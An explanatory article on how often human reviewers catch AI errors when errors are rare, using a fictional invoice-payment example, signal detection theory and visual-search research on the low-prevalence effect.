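# How often human reviewers catch AI errors when the errors are rare

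## Defining the catch rate and counting the errors that get through

Organisations that use AI systems to draft documents, read scans or propose decisions often have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. How much this protects them depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the system's mistakes that the person notices. Researchers who study factory inspection, airport baggage screening and medical screening have often found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. If the effect also applies to people who check AI output, a catch rate measured when the system made many mistakes will overstate the share that the same people catch once it makes few.

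From December 2027, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee a first group of high-risk AI systems, detect anomalies in them and override them, but it sets no catch rate for those people to reach. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that vigilance can decline when errors are rare. It calls for standard metrics of oversight performance but sets none.

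### One clerk and 10,000 payments

At a fictional company, an AI system reads incoming invoices and drafts payment instructions. An accounts clerk compares each draft with its invoice and either approves it or sends it back. A draft is wrong if it would pay the wrong sum or the wrong account. Over a few months the system produces 10,000 drafts, of which 500 are wrong. The clerk sends back 450 of the wrong drafts and 190 correct ones.

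- The error rate is the share of all drafts that are wrong: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the clerk sends back or corrects: 450 of 500, or 90%. Doctors call the same quantity sensitivity, and psychologists who use signal detection theory call it the hit rate. The other 10% is the miss rate.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the clerk sends back by mistake: 190 of 9,500, or 2%.
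- The escape rate is the share of all drafts that are wrong and go out anyway: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%. It equals the error rate times the miss rate.

The miss rate and the escape rate have different denominators and are easy to confuse. An escape rate of one wrong payment in 200 doesn't show that the clerk catches errors, because a system with a 0.5% error rate would have the same escape rate without a clerk.

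The catch rate is hard to measure because its denominator includes the wrong drafts that nobody noticed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a mostly theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, proposes a blind audit of the finished work and defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back. Another method is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test, in which experts reviewing an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, so their overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors. Similarly, if a clerk is better at spotting wrong sums than wrong account numbers, the clerk's catch rate will fall when wrong account numbers make up more of the errors, even if the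 clerk works exactly as before.

### Accuracy and approval figures

If 1% of 10,000 drafts are wrong, a clerk who approves every draft unread has a catch rate of zero but makes the right decision 99% of the time. A clerk who reads the drafts, with a 90% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate, sends back 90 of the 100 wrong drafts and approves 9,702 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 97.9% of this clerk's decisions are right. The clerk who reads nothing therefore has the higher accuracy. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014) discuss this as the accuracy paradox in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*. When most cases belong to one class, a classifier that always picks that class will score well whether or not it has learned anything.

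The share of drafts approved doesn't show the catch rate either. The careful clerk sends back 288 drafts (90 wrong, 198 fine) and approves 97.1%. A clerk who sent back 288 drafts at random would also approve 97.1%, but would catch only about three errors out of 100. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. That is a good reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement, but it isn't enough to calculate a catch rate. If the algorithm was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers could have caught every error by overriding exactly those cases, or about one in twenty by overriding 5% at random.

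Override logs also leave out the errors that reviewers miss. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations in its *Human review* guidance to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Such a log contains the errors that reviewers found, mixed with their false alarms.

A catch rate should also be reported with the false alarm rate, since a clerk who sends back everything catches 100% of errors. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, describe a prostate cancer test that, at a low cutoff, identified 98% of the men who had clinically significant disease. But it flagged 1,889 of the 2,162 men, and only 489 of those flags (26%) were correct. Since 23% of all the men had the disease, a flag barely changed the probability that a man had it.

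### When fewer errors mean fewer escapes, and when they do not

Now suppose the company installs a better version of the system and the error rate drops from 5% to 1%. The effect on the number of bad payments depends on how the clerk responds.

| Error rate | Wrong drafts | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
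| 1% | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

Three different claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the catch rate falls when errors become rare. This claim is about the reviewer, and it can be true even if the company makes far fewer bad payments than before. The second is that escapes fall more slowly than errors. The system makes 80% fewer mistakes, but at a 60% catch rate the number that get through drops by only 20%, from 50 to 40. The company still gains from the upgrade, though by much less than the error rate would suggest. The third and strongest claim is that escapes rise, so that the better system leads to more bad payments. That happens at a 40% catch rate, where 60 get through.

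If the catch rate drops at all as errors become rarer, escapes fall more slowly than errors. Escapes rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example the error rate shrank fivefold, so the clerk's miss rate would have to grow more than fivefold, from 10% to above 50%, which means a catch rate below 50%.

This puts limits on the boldest claim. If the clerk had caught only 70% of errors to begin with, 150 bad payments would have gone out under the old system, and the new one makes only 100 mistakes in total, so escapes could not rise even if the clerk stopped looking. Nor could they rise if the error rate fell below 0.5%, because the system would then make fewer than the 50 mistakes that used to escape. Escapes can rise only where the reviewer was good and the improvement in the system was moderate. (All of this is per 10,000 drafts. A company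 that trusts the new system with twice as many payments will double its escapes without any of the rates changing.)

In Lijo's model, which uses no data on human reviewers, the catch rate can fall from 90% to 50% even when the worker behaves sensibly. The longer a worker looks at a draft without finding a fault, the smaller the chance that it still contains one. Another minute of looking is worthwhile only while that chance is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there, R is the minutes needed to repair it, and c is the minutes somebody loses later if it is missed. This threshold does not depend on the system's error rate. A worker who knows the true error rate therefore checks every draft until the same risk remains, and the error rate affects only how long that takes.

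Lijo's illustrative values are 5 minutes to find a fault, 10 to repair it and 600 to clean up after it, which put the threshold at about 0.85%. Under the formula, a worker facing a 5% error rate spends about nine minutes on each draft and catches 83% of the errors. At a 1% error rate, the worker spends less than a minute and catches 15%. About 85 errors per 10,000 drafts get through in both cases, which is the break-even rate, even though the worker catches a much smaller share at the lower error rate. In a variant where the worker stops at the first fault, slightly more errors get through with better systems, at 0.84% of drafts when the error rate is 2% and 0.60% when it is 30%. A worker who believes that the system errs a tenth as often as it does lets through up to ten times as many errors as one who knows the true rate.

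Real clerks do not calculate the threshold, and Lijo shows that the escape rate stays flat under the assumed detection curve but drifts under others. Still, the model shows that a falling catch rate need not mean carelessness. In some arrangements, the clerk is responding correctly to a better system, and the company gets the benefit of the improvement as saved time.

### What a flag is worth

Rarity also changes how much to believe a flag, and this happens even if the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate stay exactly where they were. Doctors call the share of flags that are right the positive predictive value. In the terms used here,

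share of flags that are right = (catch rate × error rate) ÷ [catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)].

With a 90% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate, the clerk who reviews 10,000 drafts with a 5% error rate sends back 450 wrong drafts and 190 correct ones, so 70% of the flags are right. At an error rate of 0.5%, the clerk sends back 45 wrong drafts and 199 correct ones, so only 18% of the flags are right. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the drafts are correct at either error rate, while the number of errors caught falls tenfold.

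Whoever handles the returned drafts now finds nothing wrong with four out of five of them. That person might understandably complain, and the clerk might then send back fewer doubtful drafts, letting some wrong ones through. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the oversight of AI as a signal detection task. In that framework, the clerk would have raised the criterion (the evidence needed before objecting) without losing any discriminability (the ability to tell wrong drafts from correct ones).

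The calculation above held the catch rate fixed, as medical textbooks do. Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to treat sensitivity as a stable property of a test however common the disease is, while noting that study design and population can change it in practice. This is a fair starting point for a laboratory measurement with a fixed cutoff, though it does not always hold even there. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. The assumption is much riskier for a person, because a clerk learns from experience how seldom the drafts are wrong and can adjust to it.

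### Reviewing outputs and reviewing alerts

The clerk checks outputs that are nearly all correct, but many people who work with automated systems review alerts that are nearly all false. Suppose the company also runs a fraud monitor over the same 10,000 payments. Ten of the payments are fraudulent, and the monitor flags nine of them plus 2% of the legitimate payments. An analyst then receives 209 alerts, of which 200 are false.

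The analyst and the clerk are both looking for something rare, but about 96% of the analyst's alerts are machine errors, so the rare thing is a correct alert. The analyst's serious mistake is to dismiss a real fraud, which means wrongly disagreeing with the machine, while the clerk's is to wrongly agree with it. Excessive trust in the machine could explain the clerk's mistake but not the analyst's, whereas the rarity of the target could contribute to both.

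The analyst sees only the frauds that the monitor flags, so the share of fraud that the company stops is the monitor's detection rate times the analyst's. If the monitor flags nine of ten frauds and the analyst recognises eight of those nine, the analyst's catch rate is 89%, but the company has stopped 80% of the fraud.

Alerts can be mostly correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the US food assistance programme, assumes that 80% of the AI system's flags correspond to real errors, that the system flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors put in front of them. Under these assumptions, reviewing only the flags fixes 64% of the detectable errors and none of the kinds the system cannot detect. The reviewers' 80% is a correction rate for alerts that are mostly right, so it should not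 be used for the clerk, who has to find one wrong draft among a hundred with no alert.

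## Predicting the fall with signal detection theory

The catch rates of 60%, 50% and 40% in the payments example were assumed. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how far a reviewer's catch rate should fall as errors become rarer. The theory began in the 1950s with engineers studying signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists later used it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* also describes its use in baggage screening and the reading of medical images.

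### Two bell curves and a cutoff

Suppose a single number represents how suspicious the clerk is of a draft after comparing it with its invoice. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. A correct draft may look odd because the supplier is new, and a wrong one may look ordinary. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, and both curves have the same width.

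The unit of suspicion is the standard deviation, a measure of a curve's width. About 68% of the drafts in a group lie within one standard deviation of the group's average. If the average for correct drafts is set at zero, the average for wrong drafts is d′ ("d prime"). A larger d′ means the clerk can better tell the two groups apart. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the clerk can only guess.

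The clerk sends back every draft that raises their suspicion above a cutoff, called the criterion. The catch rate is the share of the area under the wrong-draft curve that lies above the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the same share for the correct-draft curve. With a d′ of 2 and a cutoff of 1, halfway between the two averages, the clerk catches 84% of wrong drafts and sends back 16% of correct ones. Raising the cutoff lowers both rates.

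Two reviewers can therefore have different catch rates but be equally good at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people who take a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the earlier faces but wrongly claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second is more willing to say yes.

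To calculate d′ from data, convert each rate into a number of standard deviations (Excel's NORM.S.INV function does this, and statisticians write it as z) and subtract:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The clerk who caught 90% of wrong drafts with a 2% false alarm rate has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. The experts in the *EduPanel* test, who caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, had a d′ of about 1.1. The experts' figure is rough because it pools different people and different kinds of error.

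### Why rarity raises the cutoff

If a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a draft's suspicion is also 2, the draft looks exactly as bad as the average wrong draft. At that point the wrong-draft curve is 7.4 times as high as the correct-draft curve, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If half of all drafts are wrong, this one has an 88% chance of being wrong. The chance falls to 45% if 10% of drafts are wrong, and to 7% if 1% are. The rarer errors are, the less likely the draft is to be wrong, even though it looks the same, just as rarity lowered the share of the clerk's flags that were right.

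A reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should send a draft back if approving it has the higher expected cost. Landy derives from this the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies an objection. With p for the error rate, it is

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss].

The cost of a false alarm is the extra cost of returning a correct draft instead of approving it, and the cost of a miss is the extra cost of approving a wrong draft instead of returning it. On the scale of suspicion, the best cutoff is

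d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, and the second is the distance that rarity and costs move the cutoff away from it. Some publications, among them *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, measure from the midpoint and so give only the second term, which matters to anyone comparing published values.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this rule means sending back any draft that is more likely to be wrong than right. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it means sending back any draft with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. These thresholds don't depend on the error rate, but when errors are rarer, a draft must look more suspicious to reach the same threshold.

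### When both mistakes cost the same

These are the results per 10,000 drafts for a reviewer who has a d′ of 2, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and always uses the best cutoff.

| Error rate | Wrong drafts | Best cutoff | Catch rate | False alarms | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.00 | 84% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.10 | 46% | 161 | 539 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.30 | 10% | 5 | 90 |

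The number of errors falls fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number the reviewer misses falls only about ninefold. The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row.

As in Lijo's model, the lower catch rate in the bottom row is a sensible response to a better system, though a manager who saw only that row might conclude that the reviewer had stopped paying attention. If the reviewer had kept the cutoff at 1 after the error rate fell to 1%, they would have caught about 74 more errors but raised some 1,566 more false alarms, a much worse result if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result with a signal detection model of people who take advice from an AI system. A general leaning towards acceptance improves the person's accuracy when the system is more accurate than the person, but can reduce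 it when the person is more accurate.

In the bottom row, the ideal reviewer makes 95 wrong decisions per 10,000 drafts, compared with 100 for someone who approves everything unread. An organisation that regarded the two mistakes as equally bad would have little reason to pay for the review.

Much depends on d′. The next table gives the catch rate of an ideal reviewer, again with equal costs.

| d′ | Catch rate at a 50% error rate | At 10% | At 1% |
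|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 46% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% | 49% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 80% |

When errors become rare, a reviewer who can easily tell wrong drafts from right ones catches only a slightly smaller share of them, because a typical wrong draft still gives strong enough evidence to outweigh the low odds of an error. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer with a d′ near 1, like the *EduPanel* experts, would almost never have reason to object.

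### When a miss costs far more

Misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful. For a baggage screener, as Landy points out, a false alarm means a second search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss could mean a hijacking. The severity of a miss lowers the best cutoff, while the rarity of weapons raises it. The formula adds these two effects, so they can cancel out.

Here are the results per 10,000 drafts for the same reviewer, with a d′ of 2, but now each miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

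| Error rate | Wrong drafts | Catch rate | False alarms | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 830 | 98% | 4,940 | 15 |
| 3% | 300 | 94% | 3,200 | 18 |
| 1% | 100 | 84% | 1,570 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% | 155 | 6 |

At a 1% error rate, the odds are 99 to 1 against an error, and treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm exactly offsets them. The cutoff returns to the midpoint and the catch rate to 84%. The reviewer also raises about 1,570 false alarms, and only one flag in twenty is right. If the organisation won't pay people to check that many flags, it can't expect that catch rate from a reviewer with this d′.

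The number of escapes hardly changes as the error rate falls from 8.3% to 1%, although the system makes about an eighth as many errors. It rises slightly, from 15 to 18, as the error rate falls from 8.3% to 3%, because the error rate shrinks by a factor of 2.8 while the miss rate grows by a factor of 3.3. So more errors can get through when the system is better, even if the reviewer sets the cutoff correctly. The organisation still gains, because it has far fewer false alarms to deal with. Escapes fall once errors are rare enough. At an error rate of 0.1%, the system makes only ten errors, and about six get through.

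### Turning one measurement into a forecast

The formulas can also be used to infer from a reviewer's cutoff how the reviewer weighs misses against false alarms. At a 5% error rate, the payments clerk had a d′ of 3.34 and a cutoff of 2.05. If that was the best cutoff, the clerk was treating a miss as about five times as bad as a false alarm. With the same d′ and the same weighting, the best cutoff at a 1% error rate is 2.55. At that cutoff, the catch rate drops from 90% to 78%, and 22 errors per 10,000 drafts escape. A forecast that assumed a constant 90% catch rate would have predicted 10.

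This gives a rough standard for judging someone else's estimate. If the same clerk caught only 50% of errors at the new error rate, a sensible adjustment of the cutoff would not be enough to explain it. Either the clerk now weighs misses against false alarms differently, or something the theory doesn't cover has gone wrong.

The calculation depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the reviewer, which may differ from how bad it is for the organisation. A clerk who hears complaints about every delayed payment, but never learns which incorrect payments went out, may treat a false alarm as worse than a missed error. The clerk could then be acting rationally while catching far fewer errors than the company needs.

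### People adjust less than they should

According to Landy, people in experiments usually move the cutoff in the right direction when targets become rarer or the stakes change, but not as far as the formula requires. Psychologists call this too-small shift "conservatism", which is confusing because they also call a high cutoff "conservative".

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports an experiment with about 200 people in each of five conditions. Some conditions varied what participants expected, and others varied what they stood to earn. In all five, participants moved their cutoffs, but not far enough to reach the best position. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, people performing a visual detection task also shifted their cutoffs too little to maximize their earnings. The researchers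 predicted the shifts best by assuming that participants acted on their own weightings of the probabilities and rewards. Landy mentions a different explanation, that people are doing the best they can but the noise in their evidence doesn't follow a bell curve.

Feedback and financial penalties don't reliably fix this. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes memory tests in which participants had little or nothing to remember, so they would have done better to follow a simple rule based on the odds or the stakes than to judge each item. In one version, participants received a reprimand after every critical error but still made such errors at least 25% of the time on average. A personal financial penalty led to similar results. Most participants kept relying partly on information they knew was worthless. Reviewers of AI output may likewise keep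 reacting to how each draft looks, even after learning from long experience that nearly all drafts are fine.

If so, catch rates will fall less than the ideal figures suggest. With equal costs and a 1% error rate, a reviewer who has a d′ of 2 and moves the cutoff only half as far as the formula requires will catch 44% of errors instead of 10%, but will raise 157 false alarms per 10,000 drafts instead of five.

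But adjusting too little can also lower the catch rate when misses are much worse than false alarms. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a reviewer adjusts fully for the rarity of errors but only half as much as they should for the seriousness of a miss. At a 1% error rate, this reviewer also catches 44% of errors, while the ideal reviewer catches 84%. So whether a reviewer who adjusts too little catches more or fewer errors than the formula predicts depends on which of the two they underadjust for. Landy also cites evidence that the effects of rarity and seriousness don't simply add up in real people as they do in the formula.

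How people learn how common errors are probably matters too. According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people often underuse frequencies they have only read about, but several studies found that they do respond to frequencies they have experienced. Telling a clerk in a memo that the new system errs 1% of the time may therefore change the clerk's behaviour less than a few months of reviewing correct drafts.

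Reviewers may struggle to find the best cutoff from feedback on their results. Bohil and Maddox, in *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization*, found that people came closer to the optimum when departures from it lost them more. In the equal-cost example with a 1% error rate, a reviewer who stops objecting makes only five more wrong decisions per 10,000 drafts than an ideal reviewer. A reviewer is unlikely to notice that difference from experience, and so could drift from objecting rarely to never objecting.

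Most of these experiments asked people to judge pictures or memories, not the work of a machine. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier, related research on people using automated aids that offer a diagnosis. That research suggests that people shift their cutoff towards the aid's diagnosis, though again by less than they should.

### What the model leaves out

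The model takes as given how well the reviewer examined the draft. But a clerk who expects no errors may spend ten seconds on a draft that used to get a minute, or check the sum and skip the account number. Either change weakens the evidence and so lowers d′. Lijo's model of checking time covers the shorter checks, and experiments on visual search have studied people who stop looking too early.

Reviewers also have lapses of attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs, among other things, enough self-control to keep paying attention. Their example is someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. In the signal detection model, every case gets the same attention, and rarity affects only the final decision.

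Lapses and a higher cutoff both lower the catch rate, but for the same drop in catch rate, a higher cutoff reduces false alarms more. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff of 1 starts approving half the drafts without reading them. The catch rate drops from 84% to 42%, and the false alarm rate from 16% to 8%. If the reviewer had instead read everything and raised the cutoff until the catch rate was 42%, the false alarm rate would have been 1.4%. When errors are rare, there are plenty of correct drafts, so the false alarm rate is easier to measure accurately than the catch rate, and it can help show whether lapses or a higher cutoff caused the drop.

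Some errors leave nothing for the reviewer to notice. If an invoice has the wrong account number, a clerk who only compares the draft with the invoice will see that they match. The clerk lacks sufficient knowledge of the situation, which Sterz and colleagues list as another condition of effective oversight. For such errors d′ is zero, so the clerk sends back drafts containing them only as often as correct drafts. If a fifth of all errors are of this kind, a reviewer who catches 84% of the others and has a 16% false alarm rate will catch about 70% of all errors.

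The mix of errors may also change as systems improve. If developers remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be rarer and harder to see. If d′ falls from 2 to 1 while the reviewer's cutoff stays at 1, the catch rate falls from 84% to 50%, even though the reviewer hasn't responded to rarity. Comparing catch rates before and after an upgrade can isolate a change in the reviewer's behaviour only if the errors are equally difficult in both periods.

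The exact percentages depend on the shape of the curves. Wixted notes that real data often violate the assumption of equal widths. If the wrong drafts in the equal-cost example were spread 1.5 times as widely as the correct ones, the ideal reviewer would catch 20% of errors at a 1% error rate, twice the figure in the table. The low catch rates at low error rates come from the far ends of the curves, where researchers have the least data to check the assumed shape, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size.

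### Applying the theory to the oversight of AI

Langer and colleagues propose treating the oversight of AI as a signal detection task. They call discriminability "sensitivity" and a person's readiness to report an error "response bias", and they suggest sorting the influences on each into features of the task, the system and the person. The distinction matters in practice because a clerk who can't tell a wrong account number from a right one needs better information, while one who notices the discrepancy and lets it pass may need a different view of how serious a miss is.

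They also extend the idea from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which is harder because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can calculate a reviewer's catch rate or d′. A hiring recommendation may be unfair by one definition and fair by another, so a reviewer's objection to it would count as a catch under the first and a false alarm under the second.

The proposal is a framework and includes no catch rates of its own. Researchers have begun to apply the theory to AI-assisted work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used it to study how the design of information affects people's ability to check what an AI system has extracted.

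Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways a regulator might test oversight. The regulator could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training and has a stop button, but might then approve oversight that doesn't work. Or it could have people oversee a system for a set period and record whether they detect its errors. They warn that this second method is expensive, that results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that it's unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a system update. On the signal detection model, an update that changes the error rate is a good reason to repeat it, because the catch rate can change even if the staff and the screen stay the same.

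Rare errors also make such a test harder to analyse. At an error rate of 0.5%, a test on 1,000 real drafts will contain about five wrong ones. If the reviewer catches all five, the observed catch rate is 100%, which has no z value, so d′ can't be calculated without a correction. Wixted describes a correction that subtracts half an error from the number caught, which turns five out of five into 90% and 25 out of 25 into 98%. With a 2% false alarm rate, a reviewer who catches all five errors gets a d′ of 3.3, while one who catches all 25 gets 4.1, even though neither missed any.

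## Finding out why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have mainly used visual search tasks to study why people miss rare targets, including whether people adopt the stricter criterion that signal detection theory predicts. In these tasks, a person looks at a picture and says whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Prevalence is the share of pictures that contain a target, and it corresponds to the error rate in the payments example.

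### The size of the fall

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked untrained people to look for tools in rough imitations of airport X-rays, made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

People who see few tools also get little practice at finding them, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore ran a control that separated the tools' rarity from their number. People still missed 41% of the tools when tools were rare, compared with 11% when they were common. In another experiment, where some kinds of target were common and others were rare, people missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the next most common and 52% of the rarest. A reviewer who regularly finds errors may therefore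 still miss most errors of a rare kind.

In 2007 Wolfe and others repeated the test with guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. When 2% of the bags contained a weapon, people missed 46% of the weapons. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe gave 15 beginners a similar luggage task (*The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, 2011). Fleck and Mitroff used a simpler task, in which people looked for a tool among 3 to 18 separate objects (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 2007). The last column of this table uses three sets of results to calculate how many targets people would miss in 10,000 pictures.

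| Task | Pictures with a target | Share of targets missed | Misses per 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool among overlapping photographs | 50% | 7% | 350 |
| Tool among overlapping photographs | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Weapon in luggage | 50% | 6% | 300 |
| Weapon in luggage | 6% | 15% | 90 |
| Tool among separate objects | 50% | 10% | 500 |
| Tool among separate objects | 10% | 19% | 190 |
| Tool among separate objects | 2% | 31% | 62 |

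In every task, the catch rate fell as targets became rarer, so the number of missed targets fell more slowly than the number of targets. In the task with overlapping photographs, targets became fifty times rarer, but missed targets became only about twelve times rarer.

Most of these comparisons start at 50%, a much higher error rate than an organisation would accept from an AI system. The drop from 10% to 2% is closer to the payments example. Someone who assumed that the 19% miss rate measured at 10% prevalence would also hold at 2% would have predicted 38 misses per 10,000 pictures, but the actual figure was 62.

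### Targets that almost never appear

Very rare targets are hard to study in a laboratory. If one picture in a thousand contains a target, a person has to look at 20,000 pictures to be shown 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 forbidden items in X-rays of carry-on bags. The game had supplied data from about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). Players found items that appeared in more than 1% of trials 92% of the time, but found the 30 items that appeared in less than 0.15% of trials only 27% of the time.

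Mitroff and Biggs found that the catch rate followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, lowered the catch rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in catch rates.

At these frequencies, making items rarer may reduce escapes little or not at all. If an item is in 1% of bags and players miss it 8% of the time, it gets through in 8 bags out of 10,000. If an item is in 0.15% of bags and players miss it 73% of the time, it gets through in 11. This comparison is rough because each miss rate is an average for a group of items and may not hold for an item at the edge of the group. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise, since the game's designers chose which items to make rare. Still, of these search results, this one comes closest to showing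 a rise in escapes.

Mitroff pointed out that a disease can be much more common than any particular sign of it. Cancer might be present in 1% of mammograms, while a given marker of cancer appears a tenth as often or less. The same is true of AI errors. If 1% of payment drafts are wrong and one wrong draft in fifty has the wrong account number, a clerk checking them will see a wrong account number about once in 5,000 drafts. The clerk could catch a far smaller share of those errors than of errors overall.

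### A stricter criterion

A person with a strict criterion may look straight at a suspicious object and decide that it isn't a weapon. If this is why people miss rare targets, false alarms fall along with catches while d′ stays the same.

Ishibashi and colleagues found that pattern in their luggage task. The beginners had a d′ of 3.6 both when 6% of bags contained a weapon and when 94% did. At the low prevalence, their cutoff was 0.6 above the midpoint between the two averages, and at the high prevalence it was 0.3 below. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best cutoffs would have been about 0.76 above and 0.76 below. The beginners therefore moved the cutoff in the right direction but not far enough, like the people in the experiments Landy describes.

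Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at the lower prevalence, a very large shift by the standards of psychology. The standard deviation here measures how much the results vary between people, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula for the cutoff. The average change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

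The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies that find little or no shift go unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked enough data to include. Prevalence was between 2% and 5% in most of the low-prevalence conditions and below 1% in only a few, so this evidence provides little information about an AI system that errs once in a thousand outputs.

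### Giving up sooner

People also miss targets because they stop looking before they reach them. The quitting threshold is how long a person searches without success before answering "nothing here". In the luggage task, these answers took an average of 2.7 seconds when 94% of bags contained a weapon, 1.5 seconds at 50% and 1.2 seconds at 6%.

Researchers can also use eye tracking to count how many items people look at before giving up. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes earlier work in which people missed many rare targets because they never looked at them, so a change of criterion would not have prevented those misses.

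How soon people quit searching depends on how quickly they find targets, as well as how often targets appear. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers tracked people's eye movements and secretly added a target to the picture partway through the search. When targets turned up early, people also gave up earlier on pictures that had no target. In one condition, they gave up more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people doing an ordinary search. If this carries over to the payments clerk, finding mostly obvious errors could lead the clerk to stop reading before reaching the subtle ones.

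Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, set out to separate early quitting from a stricter criterion. They first had to address a simpler explanation, that people get faster at whatever answer they give most often and make mistakes because they are hurrying. So they ran a luggage search in which 98% of bags contained a weapon. This explanation predicts that the frequent "weapon" answers would become faster, but they did not. The rare "nothing here" answers became much slower, and false alarms increased.

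Over the 1,000 trials of their second experiment, prevalence fell gradually from 100% to zero and then rose back to 100%. The criterion and the time people took to answer "nothing here" both changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time they took to report a target did not. A single criterion for the whole image could explain why people made fewer false alarms and more misses as targets became rarer, but it doesn't explain why only the "nothing here" answers changed speed. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence a person needs before accepting an item as a target and how long the person searches before giving up.

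The changes in behaviour lagged behind the changes in prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from the length of the lag that people judge prevalence from roughly their last 48 trials. If 1% of drafts are wrong, about 62% of runs of 48 drafts will contain no errors. A clerk who judges prevalence in a similar way would therefore often have recent experience suggesting that the system is perfect, even if they never missed an error.

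Ishibashi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lau and Huang in which people could tell from the background colour whether a target was likely. The colour affected how soon people gave up searching, but the share of targets they missed depended on how common targets really were.

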